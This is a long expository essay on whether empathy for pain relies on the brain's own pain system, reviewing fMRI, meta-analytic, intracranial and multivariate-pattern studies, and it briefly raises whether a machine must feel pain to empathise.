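# Empathy for pain and first-hand pain: what the brain evidence shows, and whether a machine must feel pain to empathise

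## What pain and empathy are, and how the brain's responses are compared

Empathy for pain is one person's response to another's pain. Psychologists have long studied it through behaviour and questionnaires. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have also used brain scanners, and have found that some of the same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. One interpretation is that people understand another's pain by experiencing a faint version of it. Critics think the overlap shows much less. They disagree partly because "pain" and "empathy" each cover several things, and partly because a shared brain region is weaker evidence than it seems.

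A passer-by who sees a stranger shut a car door on a finger may wince, draw back a hand and feel bad, even though nothing has touched the passer-by. *Can another person feel my pain?*, an explainer from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), begins with almost exactly this scene. In *Empathy examined through the neural mechanisms involved in imagining how I feel*, Jackson, Brunet and colleagues (2006) included a finger pinched in a door among the pictures they showed to volunteers. Is the wince a weaker version of the stranger's pain, or is it something else, such as alarm or worry, that only resembles pain from the outside?

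### Pain and nociception

When a door closes on a stranger's finger, sensory neurons called nociceptors respond to the pressure and send signals through the spinal cord to the brain. This detection of actual or threatened tissue damage is called nociception. Pain is what the stranger feels. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defined it in 2020 as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either goes with real or threatened damage to the body's tissues or is like one that does. A note to the definition adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. In *Pain Perception and Modulation*, van Strien and Hollmann (2025) describe nociception as an input to the brain and pain as one of its outputs.

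Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *The Consciousness of Pain*, a review article, cites nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, who presumably feel nothing. Conversely, people with phantom limb pain feel pain in a hand or foot that no longer exists. The brain can also weaken nociceptive signals in an emergency, so the same injury might have hurt the stranger far less if they had been running from an attacker.

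People say that a pain is "in" the finger, which obscures the difference between the pain and the physical state of the finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* compares reporting a pain in the hand with reporting a dark mark seen there. Someone who reports the mark is wrong if it is a hallucination, but someone who reports the pain is not wrong if a doctor finds nothing the matter with the hand, because the report is about an experience even though it names a place.

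Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the IASP definition ties pain to tissue damage and then allows pain without it. But if pain required an injury, an uninjured onlooker who winced could not be in pain, and no experiment would be needed to settle the matter. The IASP wording leaves open whether the onlooker is in pain, as it should, since some people do report actual pain at the sight of an injury.

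### Sensory and affective components

The sensory component of the stranger's pain is its location, strength and quality, in this case a severe throbbing in the index finger. The affective component is how unpleasant the pain is and how badly the stranger wants it to stop. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other.

*Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997) gives the clearest demonstration in healthy people that pain's unpleasantness can change separately from its intensity. The researchers used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant a painful stimulus was while its perceived intensity stayed the same. They measured brain activity with positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, changed with the unpleasantness,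 but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* describes work in which suggestions about intensity were accompanied by changes in the primary somatosensory cortex. Both results rely on volunteers' reports of their own pain, as does nearly everything known about pain's unpleasantness in humans.

Aydede's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review of Nikola Grahek's book of the same name, describes a patient with lesions in the right primary and secondary somatosensory cortex, whom Ploner and colleagues examined in 1999. The researchers applied a laser to the patient's left hand. The laser normally causes sharp, well-localised heat pain, but the patient felt something "clearly unpleasant" somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder, and wanted to avoid it. The patient rejected every word on a list that included "hot",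 "burning" and "slight pain". The affective component of pain seems to have survived with almost none of the sensory component.

Pain asymbolia looks like the reverse. Patients with this rare condition, which usually follows damage to the posterior insula and nearby cortex, recognise a stimulus as painful and can say where it is, yet they may smile or laugh when tested. Grahek thought they had the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. But Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, point out that doctors have also described such patients as indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks. Klein thinks they have stopped caring about their bodies in general. If he is right, asymbolia is weaker evidence about the components of pain. The hypnosis result is safer evidence that unpleasantness can vary on its own.

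This distinction lets us ask which part of the pain, if any, the wincing passer-by shares. It is much easier to believe that they share some of the unpleasantness than that they feel a throbbing index finger.

### What "empathy" covers

Suppose the passer-by does feel a jolt of unpleasantness because the stranger is hurt, and knows that the hurt belongs to the stranger. This is affective sharing. *Pain Mirrors*, a study of how people respond to faces in pain, defines empathy in much the same way, as a state similar to the other person's together with awareness of whose state it is. *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* also makes it a condition of empathy that observers recognise their own emotion as a response to the other person's. Without that recognition, the response is emotional contagion, as when a baby in a pushchair starts to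 cry because the stranger yelled, with no idea where the distress came from.

Perspective-taking is working out what the stranger thinks or feels. The passer-by may reason that the finger will throb for hours, or that the stranger is embarrassed and would rather not be watched. None of this requires feeling anything, so even a bully may judge very accurately how much a trapped finger hurts.

The passer-by can take at least two approaches, imagining how the stranger feels or imagining their own finger in the door. Jackson and colleagues showed 34 volunteers the same photographs of hands and feet under both instructions, and under a third, which was to treat the limb as plastic and rate the damage to it. The volunteers rated the scenes as more painful when they imagined themselves in them than when they imagined someone else, and they answered slightly faster (about 1.38 seconds against 1.47).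 *Acute psychosocial stress* summarises an experiment in which people who concentrated on the other person's feelings reported more concern for that person, while those who put themselves in the other's place reported more distress of their own.

Those two reactions are called empathic concern and personal distress. Empathic concern is caring about the stranger's welfare and wanting it to improve, and it leads the passer-by to help. Personal distress is being upset for oneself. A passer-by who feels sick, looks away and hurries on is reacting strongly to the stranger's pain but doesn't help. *Pain Mirrors* allows that concern and distress can occur together, which fits most people's experience of accidents.

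Finally, the stranger sees a pained face and hears "Are you all right?" This is expressed empathy. It usually comes from one or more of the states above, but the stranger cannot see those states, and a polite person can say the words without being in any of them.

### The brain regions involved

The same few brain regions appear repeatedly in this research, and any short description simplifies them. Van Strien and Hollmann stress that no region deals only with pain, and that the older idea of a fixed "pain matrix" has given way to one of changing activity spread widely over the brain. The descriptions below mostly follow their review, but those of the last two regions follow Jackson and colleagues.

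| Region | Where it lies | What researchers connect it with |
|---|---|---|
| Somatosensory cortex (primary and secondary) | Behind the central groove on the brain's outer surface, and below it at the side | Touch, and the place and strength of a pain |
| Posterior insula | The back of a fold of cortex hidden inside the side of the brain | Intensity, location and kind of sensation from the body |
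| Anterior insula | The front of the same fold | The emotional side of bodily feelings, and many tasks that demand attention |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | On the inner surface of each hemisphere | Negative emotion, control of behaviour and reactions to pain |
| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe | Threat, stress and the emotional side of pain |
| Temporoparietal junction | At the side, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Taking another person's perspective, and telling self from other |
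| Medial prefrontal cortex | At the front, on the inner surface | Attributing feelings and other mental states to people |

Much of what recent authors call the mid-cingulate cortex is called the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate in older papers, so two studies that seem to disagree about the cingulate may be describing the same area.

### How a scanner compares "pain" with "no pain"

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels bring in more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses. Blood that has given up its oxygen slightly weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when fresh blood replaces it. This blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it.

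The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Jackson and colleagues scanned 18 volunteers, recording the whole brain every two seconds in voxels of 3 by 3 by 4.5 millimetres. A single reading means little because the signal has no natural zero and drifts over time, so researchers compare readings between conditions. For every painful scene, such as a hand caught in a drawer, the volunteers also saw a similar but harmless one, such as a hand resting on the drawer's handle.

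In its simplest form the analysis fits an equation to each voxel:

signal = (a × expected response to painful scenes) + (b × expected response to harmless scenes) + error

Researchers build the expected response to each type of picture by placing a standard BOLD curve at each moment when a picture of that type appeared. Jackson and colleagues varied the length of the trials between 3.6 and 5.4 seconds, which helps separate slow curves that overlap. The fit gives values for a and b, and the contrast is the difference a − b. If that difference is reliably above zero across the volunteers, the voxel is coloured on the activation map.

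Whether a brain map shows a region as reliably active depends on the statistical threshold. At a threshold of one in a thousand, a brain of 100,000 voxels would yield about a hundred false positives by chance. Jackson and colleagues used that threshold, along with a minimum cluster size, only in regions where earlier studies of pain had led them to expect activity, and corrected for the number of tests everywhere else. This compromise is defensible, but it makes activity easier to find where the researchers expected it.

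A contrast also keeps everything that differs between the two kinds of picture. Subtracting the response to a hand on a drawer handle from the response to a hand caught in the drawer removes what the hand and the drawer contribute, but not the effect of an injury being more arresting to look at. Volunteers in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* judged each of 256 photographs of hands and feet. Judging pictures keeps people attentive, but it cannot make a harmless picture as gripping as a painful one. The study also compared patterns of activity across many voxels at once. Brain signatures, which are fixed sets of weights that turn a whole scan into a single score, use the same approach.

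### Why activity does not reveal the feeling

Suppose the contrast shows activity in the passer-by's anterior insula. Concluding that the passer-by is in something like pain, because this region is active when people are in pain, would be a reverse inference, which reasons from an active region back to a mental state. Such an inference is only as good as the region is selective. If painful and painless occasions are equally common, and a region responds on 90 per cent of the painful ones and 10 per cent of the painless ones, activity there means a 90 per cent chance of pain. If it responds on 80 per cent of the painless ones, the chance is about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance without any brain data.

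Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific*, directly tested how selectively the insula responds to pain, using electrodes inside the brains of six patients. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes to find the source of the patients' epileptic seizures, and 47 of the recording points were in the insula. The researchers gave the patients four kinds of stimulus, each lasting a twentieth of a second: a laser pulse that felt like a painful pinprick, a vibration on the fingertip, a loud tone and a flash of light. The patients rated all four as about equally intense. The researchers presented each kind in a separate block so that expecting the laser would not affect responses to the others.

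All four stimuli produced the same large, two-peaked wave in both the front and the back of the insula. The first peak came about 89 milliseconds after the tone and 184 after the laser, a difference the researchers attributed to how long each signal takes to reach the cortex. That peak was also larger for the tone than for the laser. The waves seemed to come from the same places. When the researchers used an algorithm to split the recordings into separate sources, sources common to all four stimuli accounted for 88 per cent of the first peak of the laser response and 95 per cent of the second. A small remainder was shared with touch, and no source was specific to pain.

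Liberati and colleagues suggest that most of this activity reflects noticing and reacting to events that stand out, whichever sense detects them. That would explain why an earlier study found no consistent response in the posterior insula to harmless stimuli, because it used mild warmth, which hardly stands out. The same applies to any comparison with a control condition that doesn't stand out.

The result has limits. A laser pulse lasting a twentieth of a second is very different from an hour of pain in a crushed finger, and other researchers have found that blood flow in the posterior insula follows the intensity of ongoing pain. Each electrode also records from a large population of cells, so neurons that respond only to pain could go undetected, though recordings from monkeys suggest that such neurons are very sparse. The insula may still do something particular for pain, but the recordings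 undermine the use of a large insular response as proof that someone is in pain. If a beep can produce one, the sight of a stranger's finger caught in a door might well do so in a passer-by who shares none of the stranger's pain.

Engineers can give a robot an artificial pain signal, an internal variable that registers damage and makes the robot avoid it. A chatbot with no such signal can produce words that people take as sympathetic. Whether a machine must feel pain to empathise depends partly on the kind of empathy meant and partly on what the brain evidence shows about how people empathise.

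## The case that we use our own pain system to understand another's pain

The simplest explanation of the passer-by's wince is that seeing a door close on a stranger's finger sets off some of the same brain processes as having it close on one's own. On this view, the shared processes give the passer-by both a feeling and a way of knowing what the stranger feels. Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner (2019), in *Imaging empathy and prosocial emotions*, call this the shared representations account, in which empathy for an emotion engages neural processes that also underlie the first-hand experience of that emotion. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a paper on how people behave when they give or relay orders, says more bluntly that we understand what others feel "by processing their pain within our own pain system".

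Both wordings cover claims of very different strength, and people often cite evidence for the weakest in support of the strongest.

### Shared regions, shared cells and shared content

The weakest claim is that the same part of the brain, such as the anterior insula, becomes more active both when people feel pain and when they observe it in others. An fMRI contrast can establish this, but not much more. Each voxel in Jackson and colleagues' experiment had a volume of about 40 cubic millimetres, and that much cortex contains at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. One group of these neurons could respond to a person's own pain while another group, mixed in with the first, responded to other people's.

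A stronger claim is that the same cells fire when we feel pain and when we see someone else in pain. Testing this in people requires electrodes inside the brain, which researchers can use only in patients who need them for medical reasons. Even if a cell fires in both cases, it might be signalling only that something alarming has happened.

The strongest claim is that the activity encodes pain in both cases, and not merely danger, unpleasantness or a call for attention. Strictly speaking, this is what "shared representation" means. It must also be true for the passer-by to learn about the stranger's pain from their own reaction. A reaction that encodes only alarm would be much the same for a trapped finger as for a near miss with a bus, so the passer-by would need other evidence to tell that the stranger is in pain.

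In *The Anatomy of Suffering* (2016), Zaki, Wager and colleagues, who had taken different views of the overlap, suggest breaking pain down into components to work out what would count as evidence of shared content. Someone who hits their hand with a hammer registers where the pain is, how strong it is and that it is a crushing pain. They also feel discomfort and arousal, attend to the hand, want the pain to stop, rub the hand and learn to be more careful with hammers. Almost all of these components also occur without pain. For example, arousal and attention play a part in anger and pleasure.

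Zaki and colleagues therefore propose taking a pattern of brain activity that responds to pain and testing it on a long list of other experiences, such as seeing disgusting pictures, losing money and doing sums. If the pattern responds to painful heat, painful pressure and other people's pain but to nothing else on the list, then first-hand and observed pain probably share something specific to pain. If it also responds to disgusting pictures and lost money, they share only negative emotion. If it responds to sums and winning money as well, they share only arousal. Few empathy experiments have tested close to the whole list. Analyses of patterns across many voxels have so far produced conflicting results on whether first-hand and observed pain share something specific to pain.

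### Couples and electric shocks

Most later work builds on an experiment designed to test whether feeling pain and empathising with another's pain involve shared brain regions. In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, Singer and colleagues (2004) recruited couples and scanned one partner while the other stayed in the same room. Both received painful electric shocks, and a cue showed the person in the scanner who each shock was for. The researchers could then compare the brain's response to a shock with its response to learning that a loved one was getting a similar one.

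Couples were a good choice because a volunteer is likely to care when a partner is hurt. The volunteer learned of the partner's pain from a signal and saw no wound or grimace, so the sight of an injury cannot explain the result.

Both the volunteer's own shocks and the signal that the partner was being shocked activated the anterior insula on both sides, the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Only the volunteer's own pain activated the posterior insula, the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex, the primary somatosensory and motor cortex, and a part of the cingulate further back. From this, Singer and colleagues concluded that only the affective part of the pain network mediates empathy. On this view, the passer-by in the car door example shares how bad the trapped finger feels, but not the throbbing.

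There is good evidence that empathy for pain and first-hand pain share brain regions, but much weaker evidence that they share content, because a cue that your partner is being hurt is alarming as well as painful to see. Liberati and colleagues found that a loud tone can produce a large response in the insula, and an alarming cue could plausibly do the same. The volunteers had also felt the shocks themselves, so the cue may have reminded them of their own pain or made them dread the next shock.

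Singer and colleagues found that volunteers with higher empathy scores had stronger responses in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, so the activity probably had something to do with the partner. But this result doesn't distinguish shared pain from alarm, since people who mind more about a partner's pain will presumably also find the cue more alarming.

### Pictures of injuries and abstract cues

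A single experiment with a few regions above threshold could mislead, so it helps to know whether the finding repeats. Lamm, Decety and Singer (2011), in *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks*, pooled fMRI studies of empathy for pain. For 32 studies they used the published coordinates of peak activity. For nine studies they had the full statistical images, which also include activity too weak to appear in a published list of peaks.

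Both analyses found the same core areas, the anterior insula on both sides and a stretch of the medial and anterior cingulate cortex, which overlapped with the areas active in first-hand pain. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a larger meta-analysis, pooled 1,112 participants and 527 reported peaks and found the same core, with 34 studies contributing to the cluster around the left anterior insula and 23 to the one in the cingulate. It also compared these results with 180 studies of painful stimulation. The anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded to both observed and first-hand pain, but painful stimulation activated the mid-cingulate more consistently than observed pain did, along with the posterior insula and the somatosensory cortex.

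Lamm and colleagues also used the nine full images to compare two kinds of experiment. In the picture-based kind, volunteers see a body part in a painful situation, such as the hand in a drawer in Jackson and colleagues' study. In the cue-based kind, such as the couples experiment, an abstract signal tells them that someone is in pain. The core regions responded in both kinds, but the other regions that responded with them differed.

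| | Pictures of body parts in painful situations | Abstract cues that someone is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior insula and cingulate cortex | Active | Active |
| Somatosensory areas | Active | Not active |
| Other regions with a stronger response | Inferior parietal and ventral premotor cortex, which help people understand actions | Precuneus, ventral medial prefrontal cortex, superior temporal cortex and temporoparietal junction, which people use to think about mental states |

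Some laboratories had reported somatosensory activity when volunteers observed pain and others had not. Lamm and colleagues suggest that this apparent conflict arose because the laboratories were running different kinds of experiment. A photograph of a finger in a door shows which finger is hurt, what kind of pressure is on it and roughly how much, which is the sort of information the somatosensory cortex processes. A coloured signal that another person is in pain contains none of this, so the volunteer has to work out what that person must be feeling.

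The couples experiment's finding about somatosensory cortex is therefore less general than its title suggests. In cue-based studies, people can respond to another's pain without measurable activity there. But when they see the injury, as the passer-by does, the somatosensory cortex often responds as well.

The 32 studies are evidence that first-hand pain and empathy for pain activate some of the same brain regions, but they do not establish that those regions are responding to pain itself. In almost all such experiments, the painful condition is also more upsetting and attention-grabbing than the comparison condition, and pooling experiments that share this weakness does not remove it. Lamm and colleagues themselves interpret the core regions broadly, as representing overall feeling states and guiding behaviour, whether the event concerns oneself or someone else. A region with that function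 would also be active in many situations without pain.

### The same regions with different partners

A brain region's function may also depend on which other regions it is exchanging signals with. Zaki, Ochsner and colleagues (2007) raised this concern early, in *Different circuits for different pain*. They scanned 13 volunteers under two conditions. In one, a probe on the right forearm delivered five 20-second periods of painful heat, separated by 30 seconds of harmless warmth at 38°C. The researchers set the painful heat between 45 and 50°C for each person, so that the pain felt like about seven out of ten. In the other condition, the volunteers watched a two-minute film of 17 injuries, including a footballer's leg breaking and a girl being struck by a train.

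As expected, parts of the cingulate and the right anterior insula were active in both conditions. The researchers then looked within each volunteer for other regions whose activity rose and fell over time with activity in these two. They also checked whether volunteers with a strong response in the shared regions had a strong response elsewhere.

When the volunteers were in pain themselves, activity in the anterior insula correlated with activity in the middle part of the insula and in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that can turn pain signals from the spinal cord up or down. When they watched other people's injuries, activity in both the anterior insula and the cingulate correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. This correlation was almost absent in first-hand pain. Activity in the cingulate also correlated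 with activity in the superior temporal sulcus, which helps people interpret others' movements. Only one region, in the right temporal lobe, showed the same correlation with the anterior insula in both conditions, and researchers don't usually connect that region with pain.

Zaki and colleagues point out that the cingulate might therefore be doing different things in the two cases. It might register an urge to stop something unpleasant, or it might help people suppress an urge, either to pull the arm away from the heat or to look away from a breaking leg.

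The shared-representation claim is that first-hand and observed pain activate the same brain regions, and that those regions encode the same content. This result does not affect the first part, since the experiment began by finding shared regions. It weakens the support for the second part but does not refute it. First-hand pain reaches the brain through the spinal cord and observed pain through the eyes, so even a region that encoded exactly the same unpleasantness in both cases would have to receive it from different places. The result does show that activity in the same region is not enough to conclude that the same thing is going on, as many discussions had assumed.

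The experiment was small, and the researchers accepted clusters of at least ten voxels at a threshold of 0.005, without correcting for the number of tests. The conditions differed in timing as well as in whose pain it was, because the heat came in long, regular blocks and the injuries came suddenly in the middle of a film. The method also can't show which region influences which. The evidence for overlap in the cingulate was thin, because the shared cluster was 11 voxels of 8 cubic millimetres each, which is less than the volume of two voxels as the scanner recorded them. Many other studies find overlap close to the same spot, and they are better evidence for it than this one cluster.

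### Responses in the sensory and motor systems

In *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, Riečanský and Lamm (2019) review how the parts of the nervous system that handle touch and movement respond when people see someone hurt. They note that onlookers often grimace, groan or touch the place on their own body where the other person was injured.

Much of this evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up rhythms from large groups of neurons. Rhythms of about 7 to 12 and 13 to 30 cycles a second over the sensory and motor cortex weaken when that cortex is active. Many studies have found that they also weaken when volunteers watch a painful event rather than a harmless one, and in several of these studies the change was related to how empathic the volunteers were. Scalp recordings cannot easily separate the strip of cortex that controls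 movement from the strip that receives touch, because the two lie on opposite sides of the same groove. fMRI can, and it confirms that the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex respond when people watch a painful event happen to someone.

Seeing someone else in pain also changes how people perceive their own pain. In one experiment that Riečanský and Lamm describe, volunteers who watched an actor receive painful heat rated their own painful heat as more intense and more unpleasant, and the effect was larger if they had a positive attitude towards the actor. Other researchers have found the same for electric shocks. These findings are about the closest in the literature to one person's pain adding to another's, and they involve both the sensory and affective components of pain.

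But the effect does not appear with every kind of pain. Two studies found no change in how painful brief laser pulses felt to volunteers while they watched needles entering a hand. In another study, the sight of bodily injuries made shocks feel stronger without any detectable change in the somatosensory cortex or the other core pain regions. Activity changed instead in the prefrontal cortex, the front of the cingulate and the area around the temporoparietal junction. The added pain may arise from how the brain evaluates the shock rather than from a stronger signal in the sensory areas.

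A response in the somatosensory cortex does not necessarily mean that the passer-by shares the feel of a trapped finger. The same cortex responds when people watch someone being touched harmlessly or performing an action, and when they expect an object to hurt them. The film of a needle going into a hand shows a touch as well as an injury. Similarly, the spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from pain becomes stronger when people look at pictures of painful events, but also when they look at unpleasant pictures with no pain in them.

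Riečanský and Lamm conclude that these responses are best understood as the activity of a defensive system that protects the body from injury. In their own experiment, they used a bodily illusion to make volunteers feel that another person's hand belonged to them. The stronger the illusion, the more the sensorimotor rhythms weakened when something painful happened to that hand. This fits the idea that the brain extends the zone it defends around the body to include other people, perhaps more readily when it treats their bodies as in some way its own. On this reading, the passer-by's hand jerks back because the brain is protecting it, which doesn't require a copy of the stranger's sensation.

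Riečanský and Lamm also hold that sensorimotor responses help bring the onlooker's state closer to the sufferer's, and so support understanding and a wish to help. That may well be true, since a person who flinches has at least noticed the other's pain. But the experiments mostly show that flinching correlates with empathy, which leaves open whether it produces any of the understanding. The sensorimotor findings add the somatosensory cortex to the list of shared regions, at least when people can see the injury. They are fairly poor evidence of shared content, because harmless touch and general threat produce many of the same responses.

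### Recordings from inside the brain

Evidence about shared cells is far scarcer, and for a long time it came mainly from one neuron. In 1999 Hutchison and colleagues reported recordings from single cells in the cingulate cortex of patients. One cell fired both when the patient felt pain and when the patient watched someone else's finger being pricked with a pin.

The observation deserves its fame because it showed the same cell responding in both cases, which no scan could have shown. The claim about shared cells is therefore true of at least one cell in one human brain. One example cannot establish how common such cells are, although researchers have since found cells in the rat cingulate that respond both to the rat's own pain and to another rat's. It also remains open whether the human cell's response represents pain, since a cell that warns of sharp objects would also fire on both occasions.

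The insula is central to the brain-scan literature, but there were no comparable recordings from it until Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) reported some in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*. They wanted these recordings because the BOLD signal reflects the input that a region receives as well as the firing of its own neurons, and the two can differ. When each eye sees a different picture, for example, the BOLD signal in the primary visual cortex changes with whichever picture the person is aware of, while the high-frequency electrical activity there stays the same. An insula that is active in a scanner might likewise be receiving input about someone's pain from the cingulate without its own neurons encoding that pain.

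Like Liberati and colleagues, the researchers recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted. They excluded two of the nine participants because their ratings of the films were unusually poor. The remaining four women and three men had a total of 85 recording sites in the insula. Each site measured the difference between two neighbouring contacts on an electrode, which removes most of the signal from further away.

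The patients watched 60 two-second films twice each. Half showed only a woman's hand as a belt slapped it. The other half showed only her face as she received an electric shock to the hand. The pain was real but mild, and the woman exaggerated her reactions so that the films would cover a wide range. Nothing painful happened in the first second of any film. After each film, the patient rated the woman's pain as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

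The researchers focused on electrical activity between 20 and 190 cycles a second, which follows the firing of nearby neurons quite closely. At 27 of the 85 sites, this activity was higher when the patient rated the woman's pain as greater. Chance alone would have produced about four such sites. The relationship was weaker at sites picked at random from anywhere in the brain. Almost all of the increase came from the films rated most painful. Activity rose about 6 per cent above its starting level for ratings of 7–8, less than half a per cent for 5–6, and not at all for lower ratings. Soyman and colleagues note that another team, recording from the insula while patients received heat, found that the same kind of activity rose only once the heat was reliably painful.

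Two details of the experiment count against the simplest alarm explanation, that the insula was just reacting to sudden motion. In the films of the hand, the belt moves twice, once when it is lifted and once when it comes down. Activity in the insula followed the amount of movement only when the belt was coming down, and once the researchers took the patients' ratings into account, the movement explained no more of the activity.

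Activity at ten sites tracked the ratings for hands, with positive evidence that it did not track those for faces. Six sites showed the reverse pattern, and five tracked both. Sites with these different patterns lay side by side in the same patient. If the insula produced a single alarm signal, the same sites should have responded to whichever films the patient found most alarming.

This patchwork is hard to explain with either a simple theory of alarm or a simple theory of pain. If the insula encoded pain as such, it should respond in much the same way whether the evidence for the pain was a dented hand or a lowered brow. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict ratings of the hand films from activity across all the sites, and it also predicted ratings of the face films better than chance. Training on the face films and predicting ratings of the hand films worked too. When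 they left out the five sites that responded to both kinds of film, the predictions were no longer clearly better than chance. Whatever the two kinds of film had in common was therefore present at only a small share of the sites.

Three of the patients also had microwires in the lower front part of the insula. These picked up 28 likely neurons, of which 13 fired more during the painful part of the films. Eight of those 13 fired more as the patient's rating went up, two of them for both kinds of film, three for hands only and three for faces only. Soyman and colleagues regard these responses and the high-frequency activity as arguably the first evidence that neurons in the human insula themselves encode the intensity of other people's pain.

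That is an advance on brain scans, but it does not show shared cells. The patients never felt pain in the experiment, so nobody knows whether any of the eight neurons would have fired if the belt had hit the patient's own hand. The experiment also included no emotion except pain, and Soyman and colleagues say they do not claim the responses are specific to it. They suggest showing patients films of a hand being hurt, caressed, rejected or shaken, and of faces expressing disgust, anger, fear and happiness with the same amount of movement. If researchers also applied painful stimulation to the patients, they could test all three claims on the same neurons.

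## Different brain patterns for felt and observed pain

Few people ever have electrodes in the insula, so most researchers studying whether first-hand and observed pain share content have returned to brain scans and analysed them differently. An ordinary activation map treats each voxel separately, whereas pattern analysis treats many voxels together. This can help to distinguish two groups of neurons that share the same voxels, one for a person's own pain and one for other people's. The groups are unlikely to be mixed perfectly evenly, so some voxels will hold slightly more of one than the other. The two kinds of pain could then raise the region's average signal equally but produce different patterns of stronger and weaker signals across its voxels.

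### How a pattern becomes a score

Suppose a hypothetical brain has only three voxels, each with an activity of 1 at rest. First-hand pain raises the first voxel to 3 and the second to 2. Observed pain raises the second and third voxels to 2.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activity in first-hand pain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Activity in observed pain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
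| Weights for first-hand pain | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Weights for observed pain | −1 | 2 | 0 | |

An ordinary map would show overlap, because the second voxel and the average both rise in both kinds of pain. A brain signature instead reduces the whole pattern to one score: multiply each voxel's activity by its weight and add up the results. With the weights for first-hand pain, the scores are:

- at rest: (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 2
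- in first-hand pain: (2 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 7
- in observed pain: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (−1 × 2) = 2

With the weights for observed pain, the score is 1 at rest, 1 in first-hand pain and 3 in observed pain. Each score rises with one kind of pain and does not change with the other, despite the overlap on the map.

Weights are easy to misread because a voxel can matter to a signature without responding to the experience that the signature tracks. The third voxel does not respond to first-hand pain, but it has a weight of −1 in the first-hand signature. This negative weight cancels the rise that the second voxel would otherwise add when the person sees someone else in pain.

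The same three voxels also allow a signature that responds to both kinds of pain. With weights of (0, 1, 0), the score rises from 1 to 2 whether the pain is first-hand or observed. Two signatures that each respond to only one kind of pain can therefore exist alongside a pattern common to both, and researchers who fit the two signatures separately may never find the shared pattern.

Real scans have more than 100,000 voxels, and studies often have only a few dozen volunteers, so a computer can nearly always find weights that fit the people in the sample. Researchers therefore test the weights on people whose scans they left out of the fitting. They often report a forced-choice accuracy, which is how often the higher-scoring of two scans from the same person, say of mild and of severe pain, is the one of severe pain. Random guessing would be right half the time. An accuracy of 100 per cent means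 that the score changed in the right direction in everyone tested, however small the change.

### The first pattern studies

Corradi Dell'Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier (2011), in *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity*, used patterns of cortical activity to test whether the overlap between felt and observed pain came from one population of neurons or two intermixed ones. They scanned 28 women while the women felt pain in one hand and while they looked at pictures of other people's hands. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, add that the painful stimulus was heat, and that the women only had to say whether each picture showed a left or a right hand and were not asked to empathise.

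Across the whole brain, the pattern for seeing a hand in pain resembled the pattern for feeling pain in one's own hand only in the anterior insula, on both sides. A closer analysis of regions chosen in advance also found a resemblance in the middle part of the right insula and in the mid-cingulate cortex. These results suggested that felt and observed pain share content, which an ordinary map of brain activity cannot establish. But the anterior insula's pattern for the women's own pain also resembled its pattern for unpleasant pictures with no pain in them. A commentary, *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain* (2012), interpreted the results as showing that the middle insula and mid-cingulate, unlike the anterior insula, shared information specific to the presence of pain.

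In a 2016 follow-up, nineteen volunteers received painful shocks, bitter liquids and unfair offers of money, and also learned of the same things happening to a friend. In the left anterior insula and the mid-cingulate, the patterns for pain, disgust and unfairness were partly shared, whether the event happened to the volunteer or the friend. In the right anterior insula, the patterns depended on the kind of event and on who experienced it. The shared part therefore seems to reflect unpleasantness in general more than pain in particular. The passer-by's left anterior insula might respond in much the same way to a stranger who has been short-changed as to one in pain.

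### A signature for each kind of pain

The 2011 and 2016 studies compared patterns inside small regions. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, also from 2016, reports a comparison across the whole brain. The researchers argued that a pattern should count as representing pain only if it tracks how much pain people report, does not respond to painless experiences, and works for several kinds of pain. They thought the earlier local patterns tracked reported pain too weakly and also responded to other unpleasant events.

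The Neurologic Pain Signature, a candidate brain pattern for first-hand pain that some of the same researchers had published in 2013, came from scans of 20 people who received heat on the forearm. According to Li and colleagues, it separates painful heat from harmless warmth with over 90 per cent accuracy. It performs at chance on scans of people looking at photographs of a partner who had left them, although such photographs activate the insula and cingulate on an ordinary brain map.

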